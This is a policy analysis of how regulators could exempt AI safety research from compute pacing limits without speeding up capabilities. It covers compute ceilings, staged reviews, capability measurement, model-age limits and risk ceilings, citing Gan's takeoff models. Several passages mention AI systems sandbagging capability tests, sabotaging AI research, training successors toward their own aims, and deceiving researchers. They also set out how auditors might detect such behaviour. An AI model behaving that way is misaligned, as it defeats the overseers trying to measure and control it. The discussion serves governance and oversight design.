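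Under the old WTO design, market share wouldn't matter at the start. B and C could exempt up to 75 percent of the project's compute and would count the rest against their ordinary research allowance. Lab D could then complain, but it would have to show that it lost customers because of the exempt monitor and not because B had also released a better model. If it succeeded, the regulator could reduce the exemption or require B and C to license the monitor to others.

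A country could wait a year for a remedy under the WTO procedure, which allowed 60 days for talks, 120 days for the committee to reach a conclusion and six months for the government to comply. A year is two thirds of an 18-month takeoff period, so a version for AI would need to finish in weeks, perhaps by giving D temporary access to the monitor while the regulator investigated.

Neither design measures capability. If the project also taught B and C a training method that halved their costs, a market-share limit would not detect it, and D could complain only after losing business. If all the labs found the same method, the whole industry could speed up without changing market shares. A pacing rule therefore needs its own test for capability gains. The market tests would be most useful for joint projects whose results stay secret, because publishing a result gives competitors much of the same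 benefit.

### Antitrust and shared safety research

A compute exemption wouldn't protect labs from antitrust law when they work together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded. Anthropic asked U.S. regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation they would allow. The same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000.

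Some forms of cooperation carry much more antitrust risk than others. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and labs can share test results or accident reports without revealing anything about prices. Pooling compute for safety experiments reveals more, because each lab learns how much capacity the other has and when it is free. An agreement to pause development, which Felstead also lists as a form of cooperation, is the riskiest, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back better products and a court could see that as restricting output, whatever their reasons.

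U.S. antitrust law is already more lenient toward some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a qualifying joint venture's benefits against its harms instead of automatically ruling it illegal, and companies that notify the government face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Gan thinks the racing model supports treating standards for pacing and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose. The companies that signed the White House accord will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this may create antitrust concerns.

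It would be safer for the government to set the shares of compute than for the labs to negotiate them, because labs that obey a legal cap are not agreeing with one another to limit research. The statute could then protect specific kinds of cooperation, such as shared tests, accident reports and joint experiments, while leaving prices, customers and release dates under ordinary antitrust law.

The rules should also deal with labs left out of a joint project. Suppose two of three equal labs share their exempt research and both get five months ahead of the third as a result. By the odds in Gan's model, the third lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 26 percent. A regulator could prevent this by protecting a joint project only if any lab under the cap may join on the same terms.

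## Ceilings, reviews and withdrawal of an exemption

Exempt safety research can speed up capability progress even when a lab follows every rule, so a regulator needs a way to respond. It can limit exempt compute, start with a small amount, adjust the rules as capability rises, or end the exemption. It could also choose a rule that depends less on distinguishing safety research from capability research, such as a limit on the age of the models used for AI research or a ceiling on risk.

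### A ceiling on exempt compute

A ceiling limits how much compute a lab may claim as exempt. Suppose a regulator tolerates 8 units of effective capability compute, which is direct capability research plus the amount that exempt work contributes to capability. If the regulator caps direct capability research at 5 units, exempt work may contribute 3. The table shows how large the exemption can be under different conditions, and what happens if the regulator exempts 15 units in every case. All the numbers are invented.

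| Spillover rate | Share relabelled | Largest exemption within the limit | Effective total with 15 units exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 30 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | None | 15 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | None | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | None | 7.5 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 6.5 | 11.9 |

Underestimating the spillover rate does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true rate is 0.2 and the regulator estimates 0.1, it exempts 30 units and the total reaches 11, which is 3 over the limit. If it estimates 0.3, it exempts 10 units and the total is 7, only 1 under. A regulator who knows only that the rate is between 0.1 and 0.3 should therefore exempt 10 units to be sure of staying within the limit. If the true rate is 0.2, this exempts 5 fewer units of safety research than the limit would allow.

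Knowing the spillover rate also remained valuable across 12 variants of Gan's allocation model. When safety work had no spillover, a regulator who fixed the shares in advance did at most 1.13 percentage points worse than one who knew the rate, but the gap was 7.2 to 10.7 points when there was spillover.

A ceiling is quick to enforce because the regulator sets the number beforehand and an auditor only has to compare it with the lab's usage reports. If labs report every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, the auditor could notice a breach within a month.

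A lab could try to get around the ceiling by dividing its work among several companies, each with its own allowance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) closes a similar loophole by treating companies in a formal partnership to build a model as one developer. It's harder to stop a lab from filling its allowance with the safety projects most likely to help its products. Every project might be real safety research, but the spillover rate would be higher than the regulator measured before the ceiling gave labs a reason to choose projects this way.

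### Starting near 5 percent

The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for safety compute would start near 5 percent, in case labs spent it all on capability, and rise toward 25 percent once the rules were working. A regulator could raise a ceiling on exempt compute in the same steps.

The two figures are consistent with each other. If a lab does 5 units of direct capability research and relabels all of a 5-unit exemption, its effective total is 10. An honest lab that does the same direct research and has 25 exempt units with a spillover rate of 0.2 also reaches 10. The regulator in the example tolerates a total of only 8, so it would have to start with a 3-unit exemption. Assuming no relabelling, it could then allow 7.5 units if it found a spillover rate of at most 0.4, 15 units at a rate of at most 0.2, and 25 units at a rate of at most 0.12. Even 3 units would be too much if the lab found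 a method with a spillover rate above 1, as training from human feedback may have had.

A review triggers each increase, but the AI Futures Project doesn't say how much safety progress is enough or how long a stage should last. In one workable arrangement, outside scientists would reproduce a sample of the safety results, auditors would estimate the capability gains, and the regulator would make the decision. If each review covered six months of work, the three increases in the example would take 18 months, the same length as the whole takeoff period at full speed.

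Most of the stages therefore have to come before that period. The group recommends piloting a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, although its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile. Their median forecasts for AI that fully automates software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that U.S. agencies routinely take 12 to 24 months to write a rule. If the original rule contains all the stages, the regulator can raise the limit without writing a new rule.

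A lab could game the reviews by behaving well until the limit rises. During the trial it might choose projects with no commercial value, or delay using a better training method that its safety team had found. To discourage this, auditors could check later models for methods that came from the trial, and the regulator could lower the limit again if they found any.

### Adjusting to measured capability

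A regulator could also measure how capable a lab's models are and tighten the rules when the models improve too fast. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. This measure would add private tests, which are harder to train for, and might focus on dangerous skills such as automating AI research. Government testers or outside organizations would need access to the lab's unreleased models.

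This approach detects gains from any source, including relabelled projects and undisclosed findings. But the gains from exempt work may be too small to detect quickly. Suppose a lab at the tolerated level of 8 effective units gains 12 points a year on some index. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the same lab at 11 units would work about 17 percent faster and gain about 14 points a year. After three months, the regulator would have to distinguish a gain of 3.5 points from one of 3.

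Different tests can also produce different results. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had set a new, higher trend for capability growth, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A regulator relying on Anthropic's results might have tightened an exemption that a regulator relying on Epoch's would have left unchanged.

Labs don't always give outside testers enough time for good tests. Some had only days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers often share one connection with strict usage limits, so they can't run large evaluations. A regulator would need a legal right to more time and capacity. Otherwise, a lab could avoid a bad result by limiting the test.

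A lab might also train its models to do badly on tests of AI research skills. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The auditors could briefly train the model on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and have AI auditors search the lab's research for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

Even a reliable test of the whole lab doesn't show whether exempt work caused the gain, but the regulator doesn't always need to know. Suppose the lab in the example has reached 11 effective units because its spillover rate is 0.4. The regulator can bring it back to 8 by removing either 7.5 units of safety research or 3 units of direct capability research. Cutting direct capability research keeps all the safety research, so it should usually come first. If auditors find relabelling, however, cutting the exemption makes more sense.

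### Expiry and withdrawal

An exemption can expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers or the regulator renew it. The regulator then doesn't have to find misuse to end the exemption, and the lab has to show that it still works. But useful research can also end because lawmakers are busy or deadlocked, as happened with the WTO's protection for research subsidies. To prepare for the date, a lab could rush its most valuable experiments, or make a safety team so dependent on exempt compute that refusing renewal would look reckless.

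Withdrawal depends on a finding about a particular lab, such as repeated relabelling or capability gains well above the estimate. The regulator would normally decide, and the lab could challenge the decision in court. To act within weeks, the regulator would need the power to suspend the exemption during a challenge. Cutting off all exempt compute immediately would be a mistake, because the lab would still need to monitor its deployed models and shut down dangerous experiments safely.

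A lab that ran at 11 effective units for six months returns to 8 when it loses the exemption, but it keeps the extra progress. The regulator could offset that progress by also cutting the lab's direct capability research from 5 units to 2, which would bring the total to 5. Under the square-root assumption, and ignoring growth in compute and model ability, the cut would have to last about five months. This penalty would also make it less worthwhile for a lab to use a capability gain and accept losing the exemption later.

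A lab that expects a bad finding may try to prevent it by restricting its auditors' access. According to another comment on the AI Futures Project's proposal, METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it once an audit threatened to limit training. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, and AI auditors could be given the same right. It would be simpler to suspend the exemption automatically when a lab restricts access, since the lab is the one asking for special treatment.

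### A limit on the age of research models

In comments on a draft California report about AI policy, LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, said that legal definitions should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. A ceiling on exempt compute is clear, but matching it to risk requires uncertain estimates of spillover. Other rules avoid some of those estimates by limiting something other than safety compute.

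Under one option from the AI Futures Project, a lab could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The lab could still train stronger models and sell access to them. Auditors would not have to separate safety research from capability research, but they would need to see much of the lab's internal work to tell when a model was helping with either. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that auditors with comprehensive access could verify even a slowdown agreed between the United States and China.

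The age limit has the most effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes an age limit in a version of the takeoff model. By its formulas, a lab that had run at full speed until month 3 would do research about 21 percent more slowly with a nine-month-old model than with its newest. In month 15 the difference would be about 60 percent. A lab already under the rule would advance more slowly, so the gap between its models would be smaller. The rule also delays the point at which an AI system could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own aims, and it gives the public time with a model before the lab uses it for research.

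Without carve-outs, the safety team must work with old models too, and might have to study a new model's deceptions with an assistant too weak to understand them. It is also unclear whether testing a new model counts as using it to "assist" AI research. A carve-out for safety research and testing solves both problems, but it again gives labs a reason to relabel other work as safety work, since any project that qualifies can use the newest model. The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise in which labs do AI safety research only with the compute in a published safety floor. Auditors could then identify exempt work by the compute it uses, and labs would have to publish the results.

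A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal noted that labs could easily manipulate the date when training ends. A lab could declare a model finished, start the nine-month clock, and keep improving the model through fine-tuning. If every change restarted the clock, the lab would have a reason not to fix safety problems in its research models. Auditors could allow specific repairs, but they would have to judge whether each one also made the model more capable. The same reader worried that capability would build up in models without real-world evidence of how well their alignment worked.

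Labs would also press the government to shorten the nine months, especially if a foreign rival was catching up. Because the period is the same for careful and careless labs, the rule by itself gives neither group a reason to invest in safety research, whether short-term or long-term.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term approach is to limit the danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and might require the average to stay below 1 percent a month.

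A company meets this limit by making a safety case, a documented argument that its systems and safeguards keep the risk low enough. It can train a more capable model if the case is strong, but otherwise has to slow down, add monitoring or stop using the model. Safety research needs no exemption from this rule because the risk estimate falls if a project makes models safer and rises if it also makes them dangerously capable. The rule is therefore an effects test, although it relies on predictions, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to check the estimate. Assessors would still need to know where the company uses AI to automate its own research.

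This gives companies an incentive that a compute rule doesn't. They could agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower each company's assessed risk. A lab that caught a model trying to influence its successor would have a reason to remove that model instead of just training the next one more slowly.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. The U.S. aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. If each of three companies carried a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A slowdown could therefore keep every month within the limit while the total risk grew. Gan suggests limiting the total more directly with a budget for cumulative risk. This would also stop a lab from spreading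 a dangerous project over more months by delaying it.

The estimates involve a lot of judgment. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the next month at 0.5, 0.9 and 2 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.13 percent and the company has to cut its risk. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 20 percent and the other two 40 percent each, the average falls to 0.96 percent and the company can proceed. METR's report on risk at AI companies contains no numerical estimates of this kind, so the assessors would have little experience to guide them.

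They would also need to keep up with changes inside the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A monthly ceiling would need assurance close to the highest level, but the paper finds that even the best current assessments lack features standard in older industries.

Companies would have strong reasons to influence the assessors, for instance by paying them or by showing them only reassuring evidence. AVERI, an organization that audits AI developers, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage of AVERI has raised the idea of paying for more audits with pooled industry funding. Pooling would prevent a company from choosing an assessor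 by paying the fee, but the industry could still threaten to cut the budget.

The AI Futures Project warns that government officials could also abuse the system by using risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, and nobody could prove that a judgment was biased. A compute limit that applies to every company is harder to misuse this way. IFP's criteria for near-term policy include avoiding a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. This is a reason to prefer simpler rules until assessors have a record that others can examine.

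Monthly estimates also favor research that reduces risk soon. A lab might spend its safety compute on better monitoring, which lowers next month's estimate, and neglect a project that may take two years, such as one on the goals of much stronger models. Keeping a modest safety compute floor alongside the risk ceiling would protect some longer-term research, but auditors would again have to check how the lab used that compute.

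### What a risk ceiling can promise

Governments may want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will fall no more than a year behind, but Gan shows that the two promises may be incompatible. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry about 57 times the hazard permitted for the industry, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times.

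At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute in safety research, so the halvings take 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would be impossible to keep both promises, however the compute was divided.

Under a risk ceiling, less productive safety research means longer delays. In Gan's simulation, the delay is a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if half as productive and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A government facing a rival would probably relax the ceiling long before 52 months had passed. Under a rule that fixes compute shares instead, models arrive on known dates but their safety is uncertain.

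Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, setting each rule so that it uses up the year of delay. In the main scenario, this requires an age limit of 21 months instead of nine.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe across the ten versions |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with freed compute moved to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
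| Limit on the age of research models | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |
| Risk ceiling | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |

The age limit and the risk ceiling can increase risk because most of the delay they cause comes late, when each extra month with a very capable model is dangerous. Delaying late works better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period.

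Gan finds one plan that keeps both promises, provided safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then develops models at the usual pace. Because its stock of compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of the total at first, and safety research gets the rest. At that minimum productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. But customers get no compute for 30 months, which would be hard for any company to survive.

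This plan depends on an exemption of 100 percent from the first day rather than a staged start. Gan's ceiling model has no spillover, so capability does not advance during the year of safety research. With a spillover rate of 0.2, 100 units of safety research would advance capability as much as 20 units of capability research. The formulas in Gan's allocation paper imply that the lab would then move at about 63 percent of full speed and cover roughly a sixth of the capability range that year. A regulator would have to measure spillover before the takeoff period to know whether such a year would pause development or only slow it.
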